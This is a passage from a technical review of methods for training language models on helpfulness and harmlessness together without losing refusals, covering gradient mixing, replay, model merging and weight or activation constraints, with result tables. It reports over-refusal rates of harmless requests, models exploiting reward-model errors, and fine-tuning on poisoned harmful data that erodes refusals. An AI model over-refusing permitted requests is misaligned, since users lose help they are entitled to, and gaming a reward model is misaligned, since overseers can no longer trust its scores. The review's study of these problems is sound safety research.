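*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that conflicting preferences can still interfere in this way under GDPO, even though it normalises rewards, because it combines the objectives before it updates the model. Other methods compute a separate gradient for each objective and then choose an update direction that suits both.

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from an existing method called multiple-gradient descent. Let g_h be the direction that raises the helpfulness reward fastest and g_s the same for harmlessness. The method finds the mix with the smallest length:

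α g_h + (1 − α) g_s, with α between 0 and 1

If that length is zero, no direction improves both rewards at once, at least to first order. Otherwise, a small enough step along the mix improves both by about the same amount. This is a drawback when one objective is nearly met and the other still needs much more improvement.

The new method, GAPO, therefore divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before it looks for the shortest mix. Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular, with a length of 4 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. A small step then improves the two rewards in these proportions:

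| Method | Helpfulness gain : harmlessness gain |
|---|---|
| Adding the gradients | 16 : 1 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 1 : 1 |
| GAPO with p = 1 | 4 : 1 |
| GAPO with p = 2 | 16 : 1 |

If the helpfulness gradient is longer only because its reward has a larger scale, p = 1 gives both objectives equal progress relative to their reward scales. Using p = 2 gives the same direction as adding the gradients, so the reward with the larger scale again has more influence. Li and colleagues take a longer gradient as a sign that an objective needs more work, but we can't tell from length alone whether that is the reason or the reward just has a larger scale.

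They tested the methods on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
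| GAPO with p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO with p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO achieved the best balance, but about one answer in six was still harmful. The model trained only for harmlessness was much safer because it refused most prompts. Safe RLHF barely changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to the limit on harm, so λ fell quickly. A stricter limit might have worked better.

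The same reward models guided the training and produced the scores, so some of the gains may come from exploiting the reward models' errors. GPT-4o, as a separate judge, also rated GAPO with p = 1 above Safe RLHF. To save memory, the experiment used gradients from only the last layer, so the mathematical guarantee that each small step improves both objectives doesn't cover the whole model.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply a similar idea to DPO. Their method, RACO, needs no reward models, only a set of comparisons for each objective. At each step it

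1. computes the gradient of each objective's DPO loss and adds them up using the developer's weights;
2. finds a mix of the gradients that would help the objective this weighted sum serves worst;
3. caps each objective's share of the mix at its weight;
4. adds a correction in the direction of the mix, with c times the length of the weighted sum.

Suppose the two loss gradients each have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.6. The main loss has weight 0.8 and the other has weight 0.2. A small step along the weighted sum lowers the main loss at a rate of 0.68 but raises the other at a rate of 0.28. With c = 0.5, the corrected step lowers the main loss at a rate of 0.47 and the other at a rate of 0.07.

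The cap keeps the correction from favouring the less important objective too much. If the mix gives that objective a share of 60% but its weight is 20%, the cap reduces its share to 20%. In the example with a cosine of −0.6, the cap has no effect because the mix contains only the neglected gradient and the last step sets the length of the correction.

Chen and colleagues first trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of the comparisons, people had preferred the longer summary, so the two objectives conflicted. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, every method improved quality, but only RACO also made the summaries shorter.

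The RACO experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness used Qwen and Gemma models with 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 compared the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons with each alternative. With equal weights, the range was 47% to 71%, so RACO won less than half of the comparisons with at least one alternative. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, which would give each percentage a sampling error of about 5 points.

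RACO's theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the experiments might suggest. The proof shows that if training converges, it converges to a point where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. Plain weighted training could stop at the same point. RACO changes only the path the model takes during training, which affects which of these points it approaches and how far it gets in a limited number of steps.

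In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare normalising rewards with combining gradients. Their method partly evens out the lengths of the two gradients when they agree, and removes the part of each that opposes the other when they conflict. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on everyday instructions from Alpaca and averaged its scores over three test sets.

| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
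|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

GDPO barely improved on GRPO, while ORPG improved on GRPO's helpfulness and harmlessness scores by almost 0.5 each. But most of the gain in harmlessness came on everyday instructions, where the score rose from 6.21 with GRPO to 7.06 with ORPG. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has many more dangerous requests, it rose only from 6.94 to 6.97.

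Fang and colleagues found that ORPG's gains came more from adjusting gradients that agreed than from resolving conflicts. But the size of this adjustment depends on the cosine between the gradients and is zero when they are perpendicular. In the DPO runs of Bhandari and colleagues, the average cosines were close to zero, so ORPG would have changed those updates very little.

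## Keeping old data in the mix, and merging separately trained models

Joint training needs all the data from the start, but developers often add a new objective after the model has learned to refuse harmful requests. They can then replay some of the old data during the new training, or train separate copies of the model and merge their weights.

### Why replay works

Replay mixes examples for an earlier objective into later training, so that each step follows the combined gradient

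gradient of new loss + ρ × gradient of old loss

where ρ is the weight on the replayed data. As in joint training, the old gradient pulls the weights back when they drift.

In the original two-weight model, harmlessness training ends at (1, 0). Suppose helpfulness training then uses a learning rate of 0.1 and replays harmlessness with ρ = 0.05. The harmlessness loss rises to 0.44 in about 20 steps, almost as high as the 0.5 it reaches without replay. The weights then move slowly towards (1, 2), which serves both objectives, and the loss drops below 0.01 after about 800 steps. With ρ = 1, the loss peaks at 0.17 and drops below 0.01 within 50 steps.

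When the problem is forgetting, the amount of replay, ρ, therefore affects how long the model takes to recover but not where it ends up after enough training. A short run with little replay could still stop while the model is at its most harmful. When the objectives truly conflict, ρ also determines the final compromise between them.

### Replaying refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared ways a company could preserve refusals when it fine-tunes models on customers' data and still has its own safety examples. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on school maths, film-review sentiment, or Python code.

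The most reliable method was dark experience replay, which works as follows:

1. Before the new training, store a small set of harmful requests and refusals.
2. Store the safety-trained model's logits for each refusal. Logits are the raw scores for every possible token, before the model turns them into probabilities.
3. During fine-tuning, draw examples from both the new data and this memory.
4. Minimise the new task's loss plus λ times the squared difference between the current logits and the stored ones.

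Ordinary replay trains the model only to reproduce the text of a refusal. Stored logits also record the probability the model assigned to every alternative token, so each example preserves more of the old behaviour.

The memory was 5% of the size of the new dataset, or 250 examples for maths and sentiment and 500 for code. The table gives harmful compliance, with accuracy on the new task in brackets. In the poisoned runs, 10% of the new data was harmful requests with harmful answers.

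| New data | Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8%) | 6.2% (95.4%) | 46.4% (20.7%) |
| Clean | Dark experience replay | 0.5% (22.0%) | 0.7% (94.4%) | 0.5% (18.9%) |
| Poisoned | Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% (22.4%) | 78.3% (94.5%) | 86.9% (20.1%) |
| Poisoned | Mixing in safety examples | 5.8% (21.4%) | 6.4% (94.7%) | 7.2% (19.5%) |
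| Poisoned | Dark experience replay | 2.3% (20.8%) | 5.9% (94.3%) | 1.7% (19.5%) |

Replay prevented nearly all the damage and lowered accuracy by at most three points. Storing the logits clearly helped on poisoned maths and code, but hardly at all on sentiment. With dark experience replay, compliance was only 4.8% even when 30% of the maths data was harmful. On the poisoned maths data, a memory of 50 examples, 1% of the training data, kept compliance to 3.5% and worked nearly as well as a memory of 250.

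Alssum and colleagues also tested a method that keeps no old data and instead holds the model's internal states on the new examples close to those of the safety-trained model. Compliance was low with 10% harmful data but rose to 55.6% with 20%. The low figures may not be reliable, because the results for clean and poisoned data are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error.

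The starting models had far less safety training than a commercial chat model. This may explain why training on maths raised their compliance to 66% but barely affected Meta's own Llama chat model in experiments by Cao and colleagues. It is unclear how well these results carry over to models with more thorough safety training.

After training on poisoned data, the models with dark experience replay also over-refused, rejecting between 9% and 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues don't give the rate before fine-tuning, so replay may have preserved existing over-refusal rather than caused it. They define the memory as containing only harmful requests, so adding some harmless ones from the original safety training might reduce over-refusal.

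### Alternating between objectives

Replay gives the old objective a small share of training. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead train on two objectives throughout, one with a DPO loss and one with an SFT loss.

They first prove, for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, that training in sequence can fail no matter how long it lasts. For some datasets, DPO followed by SFT always leaves the weighted sum of the two losses a fixed amount above its minimum. In the two-weight model, for example, longer stages bring the weights closer to (2, 1), where the second stage ends, but no closer to (1, 2). If harmlessness has weight λ in the sum, the result is always 0.5λ above the minimum.

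The theorem shows only that such datasets exist. It doesn't support the paper's broader statement that a model in its second stage "gradually and inevitably forgets" the first. In Bhandari and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, for example, the second stage improved performance on the first objective.

At each step, the proposed remedy, ALRIGHT, takes a DPO step with probability λ and an SFT step otherwise. The average update is the same as for the weighted sum, but each step computes only one loss. In the simplified model, the distance from the best weighted sum shrinks towards zero as training continues.

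A variant called MAXRIGHT trains on whichever objective's loss is further from its best value. Estimating those best values requires separate training runs. To save time, MAXRIGHT can compare the losses only once every k steps, but with k = 1,000 the model swung back and forth between the objectives, much as it would in sequential training.

Fernando and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF comparisons and everyday instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with those in the HH-RLHF test set. With equal emphasis on both objectives, the sequentially trained model won 66% of the time, the model trained on the sum of the losses won 84%, and the two methods that alternated between the objectives each won 86%. Differences in general knowledge were small and inconsistent. Training on the sum took up to 58% longer than training in sequence, while alternating added little time. None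 of these tests measured harmful compliance or over-refusal separately.

### Replay over six objectives

*LifeAlign* (2026) tests replay on a longer series of six datasets, which cover instruction following, human preferences, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. After each stage, the method adds a random 20% of that stage's data to a fixed-size memory, then mixes the memory into the next stage's data.

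It also changes the DPO loss so that pairs the model already ranks correctly have less influence:

loss = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

Here r is the DPO preference margin. The gradient is 4% as strong as in ordinary DPO at r = 2, and 122% as strong at r = −2, where the model prefers the wrong answer. A new pair normally starts at r = 0, where the gradient is 60% as strong, although the paper describes the loss as nearly identical to DPO for new pairs.

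After each stage, the method also edits the LoRA update before adding it to the model's weights:

1. It splits the update into components and drops the weakest, keeping 90% of the total squared size.
2. It finds the part of the update that lies along directions used in earlier stages and halves it.
3. It adds the edited update to the weights and stores a copy for use in later stages.

Suppose an earlier stage moved the weights along (1, 0), and the new update is (2, 1). The method halves the component along the earlier direction and keeps the rest, giving (1, 1). The paper calls that component a conflict, even though (2, 1) moves the weights further in the earlier direction. An update of (−2, 1) would move them back, and the method would halve its first component too. The method can therefore suppress changes that help the earlier objective as well as changes that undo it.

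The table shows the scores that a DeepSeek model gave to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over the objectives.

| Training | Score after all six stages | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| In sequence, with ordinary replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six together | 57.0 | – |

LifeAlign matched joint training, and most of its advantage over ordinary replay came from editing the updates. Editing alone raised the score to 55.6, while the new loss alone raised it to 51.8. Backward transfer also stayed positive with the stages in reverse order. With a Mistral model, however, LifeAlign beat ordinary replay by less than a point. These averages don't show how often the models carried out harmful requests.

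Developers can also reduce forgetting by choosing the new data carefully. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* removes preference pairs if the original model strongly favours either answer, if the two answers differ greatly in length, or if the text resembles general training data. Training on pairs where the original model had only a weak preference reduced general ability by 0.08 points, compared with 0.84 for a group with stronger preferences, and both groups improved alignment equally. The method aims to protect general ability, so it could be a poor choice for safety data. A short refusal paired with a long harmful answer that the model strongly favours would meet two of the three criteria for removal, but such pairs may be the ones the model most needs.

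### Averaging two models

Merging works on the weights after training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, took a model from before RLHF and the same model afterwards, and averaged them:

merged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

In the two-weight model, the weights are (1, 0) before helpfulness training and (2, 1) after it. Averaging them gives (1.5, 0.5), where the harmlessness loss is 0.125, compared with 0.5 after helpfulness training, and the helpfulness loss is 0.5, compared with 2 before it. The average keeps three quarters of both gains, but it can't reach (1, 2), which isn't on the line between the two models.

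Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B on HH-RLHF. As the model's reward rose, it got worse at translation and reading comprehension. Averaging weights gave better combinations of reward and general ability than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on weight changes. It worked best when α varied by layer.

Averaging also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed pretraining data was four times the size of the RLHF data. That was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Compared with the result Alssum and colleagues got from 50 safety examples, this suggests that a small set of replayed examples can preserve a single habit, such as refusing, but not everything a model learned in pretraining.

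Averaging doesn't always help. Harmon and colleagues were "quite surprised" that merging two models failed to reduce forgetting in their own experiments.

### When merged models disagree

A developer can also train a specialist for each objective from the same starting model, then add up their changes:

merged weights = starting weights + sum of (w × specialist's change)

Here w is the weight on each specialist. Suppose harmlessness training raises one of the model's parameters by 0.4 and helpfulness training lowers it by 0.3. With w = 1 for both, merging raises the parameter by only 0.1, so each specialist loses most or all of its effect on that parameter.

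Many merging methods try to avoid this cancellation. Some drop small or randomly chosen changes before adding the rest. Others split each layer's change into components, keep the strongest and make the specialists' components perpendicular to each other. MagMax, the method that Alssum and colleagues tested, keeps only the largest change to each weight, which is +0.4 in this example. On clean data, MagMax cut harmful compliance after maths training from 66.0% to 16.0%, a much smaller reduction than replay achieved, and lowered accuracy on code from 20.7% to 14.6%.

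Keeping the largest change has the same problem as adding rewards with different scales. A large change may only mean that one specialist was trained for longer or with a higher learning rate.

### Mixing data or merging models

Yang and colleagues compared 13 merging methods with three ways of mixing data. They trained specialist models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct using DPO on ten preference datasets. Three specialists each learned one objective (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness), and two learned helpfulness together with one of the others. The models trained on mixed data learned all the objectives in one run. The best mixing method, Hummer, removed data that conflicted with the rest.

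The paper's own merging method, RESM, was the most successful. It gives more influence to specialist models with many unusually large weight changes, and keeps more components in layers where most weights barely changed.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3, best data mixture | 60.1 | 55.6 | 92.1% | 50.1% |
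| Llama-3, plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3, RESM | 59.7 | 58.2 | 89.9% | 69.3% |
| Mistral, original | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Mistral, best data mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9% | 75.3% |
| Mistral, RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3% | 80.3% |

Helpfulness here is the average of eight tests, mostly of maths, knowledge and coding. (For the best Llama mixture, the paper's own averages for helpfulness and harmlessness are higher than the individual scores imply, so the table uses an average recalculated from those scores.)

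On Llama, mixing did better on helpfulness and safety, while RESM did better on honesty and refused far fewer harmless requests. The paper's harmlessness score, which combines how often a model answers safely with how often it answers harmless requests, rose by 35% with RESM. That gain came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests, since unsafe answers rose slightly, from 8.8% to 10.1%. On Mistral, RESM beat mixing on everything except honesty.

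Merging isn't generally better than mixing, though. On the paper's overall score, plain averaging did worse than the best mixture for both models, and only four of the 13 merging methods beat the best mixture for Mistral.

### Do separately trained objectives collapse into each other?

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, argue that objectives trained in isolation interfere with each other when a developer combines them. They call this "Axis Collapse" and propose AlignX to prevent it. AlignX first trains one specialist each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and records how its weights and internal states change. A router then sets how much each of three expert modules contributes to an answer. Two further calculations adjust those contributions according to how the experts' internal states cluster.

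The main evidence for collapse, a plot of internal states from two specialists, is weak. Points for the three objectives are clearly separated in the helpfulness model and mixed together in the honesty model. The paper attributes collapse to "disjoint feature spaces", meaning separate ones, but the plot shows overlap. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that remain in thousands of dimensions, as Cao and colleagues' probes show for harmful requests. Also, neither plotted model is a merger of specialists.

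The paper's results for Llama-2-7B also fit poorly with the claim.

| Model | Win rate on helpfulness | Unsafe answers | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.45% | 40.20% | 39.60% |
| Helpfulness specialist | 86.10% | 32.20% | 41.72% |
| Harmlessness specialist | 80.20% | 23.25% | 76.85% |
| Honesty specialist | 80.80% | 6.19% | 61.45% |
| Full AlignX | 91.15% | 29.35% | 91.10% |

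Every specialist beats the base model on all three measures, so training for one objective seems to have helped the others. The full system gives more unsafe answers than the harmlessness and honesty specialists do, so some safety was lost when Kashyap and colleagues combined the specialists, though the router could be responsible.

The headline gains, including a 171.5% higher win rate, come from comparing the base-model results with those of an earlier system, H³Fusion. The full AlignX system leads H³Fusion by much less in win rate, 91% to 80%, and gives slightly more unsafe answers. The group's earlier system, TrinityX, scored higher overall than AlignX on the same Llama model.

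### What each approach costs

| Approach | What it needs from earlier training | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Dark experience replay | 50 to 500 safety examples and their logits | Training on the memory alongside the new data |
| Alternating objectives | The full datasets for both objectives | Little, unless the method tracks each loss |
| LifeAlign | A sample of earlier data and all earlier updates | Editing the update after each stage |
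| Merging | The starting weights and the specialists' weights | A training run for each missing specialist |

Llama-2 has 32,000 possible tokens, so storing the logits for a 100-token refusal takes 6.4 megabytes at two bytes per number. A memory of 250 such refusals needs 1.6 gigabytes, which is manageable, but replaying much larger datasets this way would take a lot of storage.

Access to old data is often a bigger obstacle. Someone who downloads an open model usually gets its weights but not the data used to train it to refuse. Writing 50 new refusals is easy, and earlier experiments suggest that substitutes could work, since small numbers of examples restored refusals. Recreating the data for a subtler objective, such as honesty about uncertainty, would be much harder. Merging avoids this problem if suitable specialist models already exist, but they must have the same architecture and,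 for the methods described here, the same starting weights.

Merging is also easier to adjust. If a merged model refuses too much, a developer can try a different α in minutes, whereas changing the amount of replay requires another training run.

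## Restricting what later training may change

Replay needs old data, and merging needs separately trained models. Developers can also limit how much new training changes the model by constraining its outputs, its weights, the directions in which the weights move, or its internal states.

### Limits on outputs

The KL penalty in RLHF limits changes to outputs, and its strength depends on β. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and the reward model scores compliance slightly higher than refusal. Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of compliance by e^(reward gap/β). With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.35 points lowers refusals to 60%. With the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues chose, a gap of 0.0035 does the same.

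The penalty covers only the prompts used in the new training, so a developer could add harmful requests solely to apply the penalty to them. The developer would need the old model's probabilities for these requests but no new refusals, much like when replaying stored logits.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can leave safety unchanged when a program checks the answers. They assume that each answer follows one of several paths, each with a fixed chance of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. Training multiplies each path's probability by a weight, e^(chance of being correct/β), and rescales the results. This gives

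change in safety = covariance of safety and weight ÷ average weight

If correctness and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. But the result holds separately for each prompt in the training data, so it doesn't cover a request for bomb instructions that isn't in the data. The paper's worst-case bound is also weak. With β at 0.001 or less, as in the experiments, training moves nearly all the probability to correct answers. If the original model was right half the time, the bound then allows safety to change by its full range.

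Sequential preference optimisation adds a limit for each earlier objective. Lou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, maximise the new reward while keeping the KL divergence below one threshold and the reward for each earlier objective above another. For two rounds of training, this leads to a modified DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(r₂ − α r₁)

Here r₁ is the margin that the first round gave a pair of answers, r₂ is the margin from the current round, and α sets the importance of the first objective. Suppose the first round taught harmlessness, the second teaches helpfulness, and α = 0.1. If the more helpful answer is also the more harmless one, with r₁ = 10, the pair's gradient starts with a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the more helpful answer is harmful, with r₁ = −10, the weight starts at 0.27, so training still pushes towards the harmful answer,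 but about half as strongly as ordinary DPO would.

This works only if the new data contains pairs on which the objectives can conflict. If the helpfulness data has only harmless requests, r₁ provides little information about whether the model would refuse a harmful one.

Lou and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF, first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained with ordinary sequential DPO 76% to 77% of the time on harmlessness tests and 53% to 56% of the time on helpfulness tests. The method protected harmlessness without visibly reducing helpfulness.

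They also reversed the order and added harmless but unhelpful refusals to the data, which made the objectives conflict more. This time the protection had a clear drawback.

| α | Helpfulness reward (trained first) | Harmlessness reward (trained second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 0.05 | 6.53 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 6.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 7.13 | −1.42 |

A small α provides most of the protection, and raising it further mainly reduces harmlessness. The method also prevented over-refusal. After one pass through the harmlessness data, the model trained with it refused none of 200 harmless questions, compared with 62.5% for the model trained with ordinary DPO.

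In another test, each of four training rounds taught the model to include a different marker in its answers. After ordinary sequential DPO, the last marker appeared in 99.7% of answers and the first three in 10.7%, 1.3% and 0%. With the new method, the first three appeared in 98.0%, 77.7% and 64.7%, but the last appeared in only 83.3%.

### Springs on the weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for an earlier task:

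loss = new loss + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information for the earlier task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that are stiffest on the most important weights.

In the original two-weight model, the Fisher information for harmlessness is 1 for a and 0 for b, so the penalty is (λ/2)(a − 1)². For any positive λ, helpfulness training then ends at (1, 2), which satisfies both objectives. If the penalty instead applied equally to both weights, with λ = 1, training would end at about (1.67, 0.67), where each loss is 0.22.

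Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same difference when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in one fixed way, then in another. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly, while elastic weight consolidation allowed it to learn both. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting and makes new learning slightly less efficient, but neither study tested refusals.

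In the two-weight model, adding the penalty is identical to replaying the harmlessness loss with ρ = λ. In a real model, the penalty only approximates replay, but it needs the old data just once, to measure the Fisher information.

The approximation in elastic weight consolidation may work poorly for refusals. It treats each weight separately, so if refusals depend only on the sum of two weights, the penalty discourages raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, even though refusals wouldn't change. Safety training can also lower the Fisher information, as Guo and colleagues found, so the weights behind well-trained refusals could get the weakest penalties. Raising λ strengthens every penalty by the same factor, so it would compensate only if their relative sizes were still right.

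### Removing directions from each update

Gradient projection prevents updates from moving the weights in chosen directions. Sun and colleagues use it to protect general ability during safety training, which is the reverse of protecting harmlessness during helpfulness training. Their method, OGPSA, works as follows:

1. Compute one gradient on a small batch of helpfulness data and another on a small batch of truthfulness data.
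2. Scale the first gradient to length 1 and call it u₁. Subtract from the second gradient the part that lies along u₁, then scale the rest to length 1 and call it u₂. If almost nothing is left, drop it.
3. Compute the safety gradient g and remove its overlap with both directions: new g = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂.
4. Update the weights with the new g.
5. Measure the protected directions again every few steps (every 5 in DPO and every 30 in SFT).

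To first order, the update leaves both general losses unchanged. The method removes overlap even when it would have improved general ability.

The same steps could protect harmlessness. In the two-weight model, the direction to protect is (1, 0). At the start of helpfulness training, the helpfulness gradient is (−2, −2), and removing its overlap with (1, 0) leaves (0, −2). Training then changes only b and reaches (1, 2), where both losses are zero.

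However, the harmlessness gradient is zero at (1, 0), so OGPSA would have no direction to protect at its first step. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step would move the parameters to (1.2, 0.2). The harmlessness gradient would then point along a, so measuring the gradient again would prevent further damage. Training would end at (1.2, 1.8) with a harmlessness loss of 0.02, much better than 0.5. But OGPSA can't undo the first update, whereas elastic weight consolidation would pull a back to 1. Using the gradients of individual sampled answers, as the Fisher information does, would reveal the direction from the start, because these gradients are not zero even when their average is.

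Sun and colleagues trained two chat models for safety with SFT and then DPO. OGPSA raised the average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average gain is the mean of the relative changes on ten tests of safety and ability, so a tiny change on a very hard test can dominate it. The table shows five of the tests for Qwen.

| Test | Original model | Safety training | Safety training with OGPSA |
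|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 3.3% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.3% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 73.5% | 72.1% | 70.6% |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0% | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8% | 95.5% | 97.1% |

SimpleQA accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points that OGPSA added to Qwen's average gain. For Llama, it accounts for 15.8 points, more than the total increase of 13.2, partly because the WildChat safety score fell from 59.4% to 45.8%. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores. The recovery on IFEval is better evidence that the method preserves useful ability.

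It is unclear why removing two directions helps this much. If safety and general gradients are as close to perpendicular as those in Bhandari and colleagues' work, OGPSA removes a component less than 5% as long as the update. Sun and colleagues leave further study of gradient conflict to future work.

### Protecting the refusal signal

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect refusals during later fine-tuning. They freeze the model's weights and train small modules that edit its internal states at chosen layers and tokens. Before training, they find a few directions linked to refusal in the original model. They then minimise

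task loss + λ × average squared length of the part of each edit that lies in the refusal directions

If an edit is (0.3, 0.4) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), the penalty counts only the squared component along that direction, 0.3² = 0.09.

The penalty applies only to the new training inputs, which may include no harmful requests. It can still protect refusals because each module can move a state only along a few learned directions, which are the same for every input. If those directions are perpendicular to the refusal directions, no edit at that layer can change the refusal signal there, though later layers could still turn the edit into a change in refusal.

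The table compares RefusalGuard with LoRA after training on ordinary data. Each range covers the results from the three sets of harmful requests that Asif and Amiri used. "Rated most harmful" is the share of replies with the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating.

| Model and training data | Method | Harmful compliance | Rated most harmful | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | LoRA | 34–39% | 40–44% | 81.0% |
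| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | RefusalGuard | 3.5–5.0% | 24–27% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | LoRA | 33–38% | 39–43% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | RefusalGuard | 4.0–5.2% | 24–27% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, everyday instructions | LoRA | 34.5–39.5% | 41–44.5% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, everyday instructions | RefusalGuard | 4.8–5.5% | 26–28% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, school maths | LoRA | 39–46% | 45–50% | 78.0% |
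| Gemma-2-2B, school maths | RefusalGuard | 5–7% | 28–30% | 74.3% |

RefusalGuard greatly reduced harmful compliance and lowered Llama's accuracy by about two points. However, the safety improvement is much smaller when measured by harmfulness ratings. After training on maths, the Llama model refused at least 95% of the requests, yet about a quarter of its replies received the highest harmfulness rating. Some replies may have combined a refusal with harmful content, or one of the measures may be unreliable.

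The LoRA results are also surprisingly bad. When Cao and colleagues trained the same Llama model with LoRA on the same maths and medical datasets, it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. RefusalGuard may therefore prevent damage that gentler training wouldn't cause.

When only the penalty changed and the editing modules stayed the same, harmful compliance fell from 41% with no penalty to 12% with λ = 0.1 and 7% with λ = 0.5. The score for useful ability also fell, from 78.1% to 77.2% and 74.9%. Asif and Amiri report no test of over-refusal.

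### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning may limit forgetting even without an explicit penalty, because the model learns from answers it already tends to give. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved general abilities much better than SFT.

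They attribute this to reinforcement learning finding a solution close to the original model. Suppose any even number is a correct answer, and a model answers 4 with probability 60%, 6 with probability 20% and an odd number otherwise. Training it only on its own correct answers gives 75% for 4 and 25% for 6, at a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original. If SFT examples always use 6, the divergence is 1.61, although both trained models are always right.

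Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation in a small image network that had many equally correct answers. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in weights explained at most 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information, and changes in internal states at most 55%. This supports limiting changes in outputs rather than changes in weights or internal states, at least in that network. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

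SFT can cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, as Shenfeld and colleagues found in the image task when they chose labels that kept the network as close as possible to the original. In a science task, training only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as reinforcement learning that also penalised wrong ones, so penalising wrong answers was not the key difference. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) disputes the size of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning, arguing that SFT "Forgets Far Less than You Think".

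None of these results concern refusals, and a small KL divergence on maths problems doesn't guarantee a small one on harmful requests. Cho and colleagues tested harmlessness more directly, in Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning on maths or code. On average, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. But the SFT models came from other teams and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

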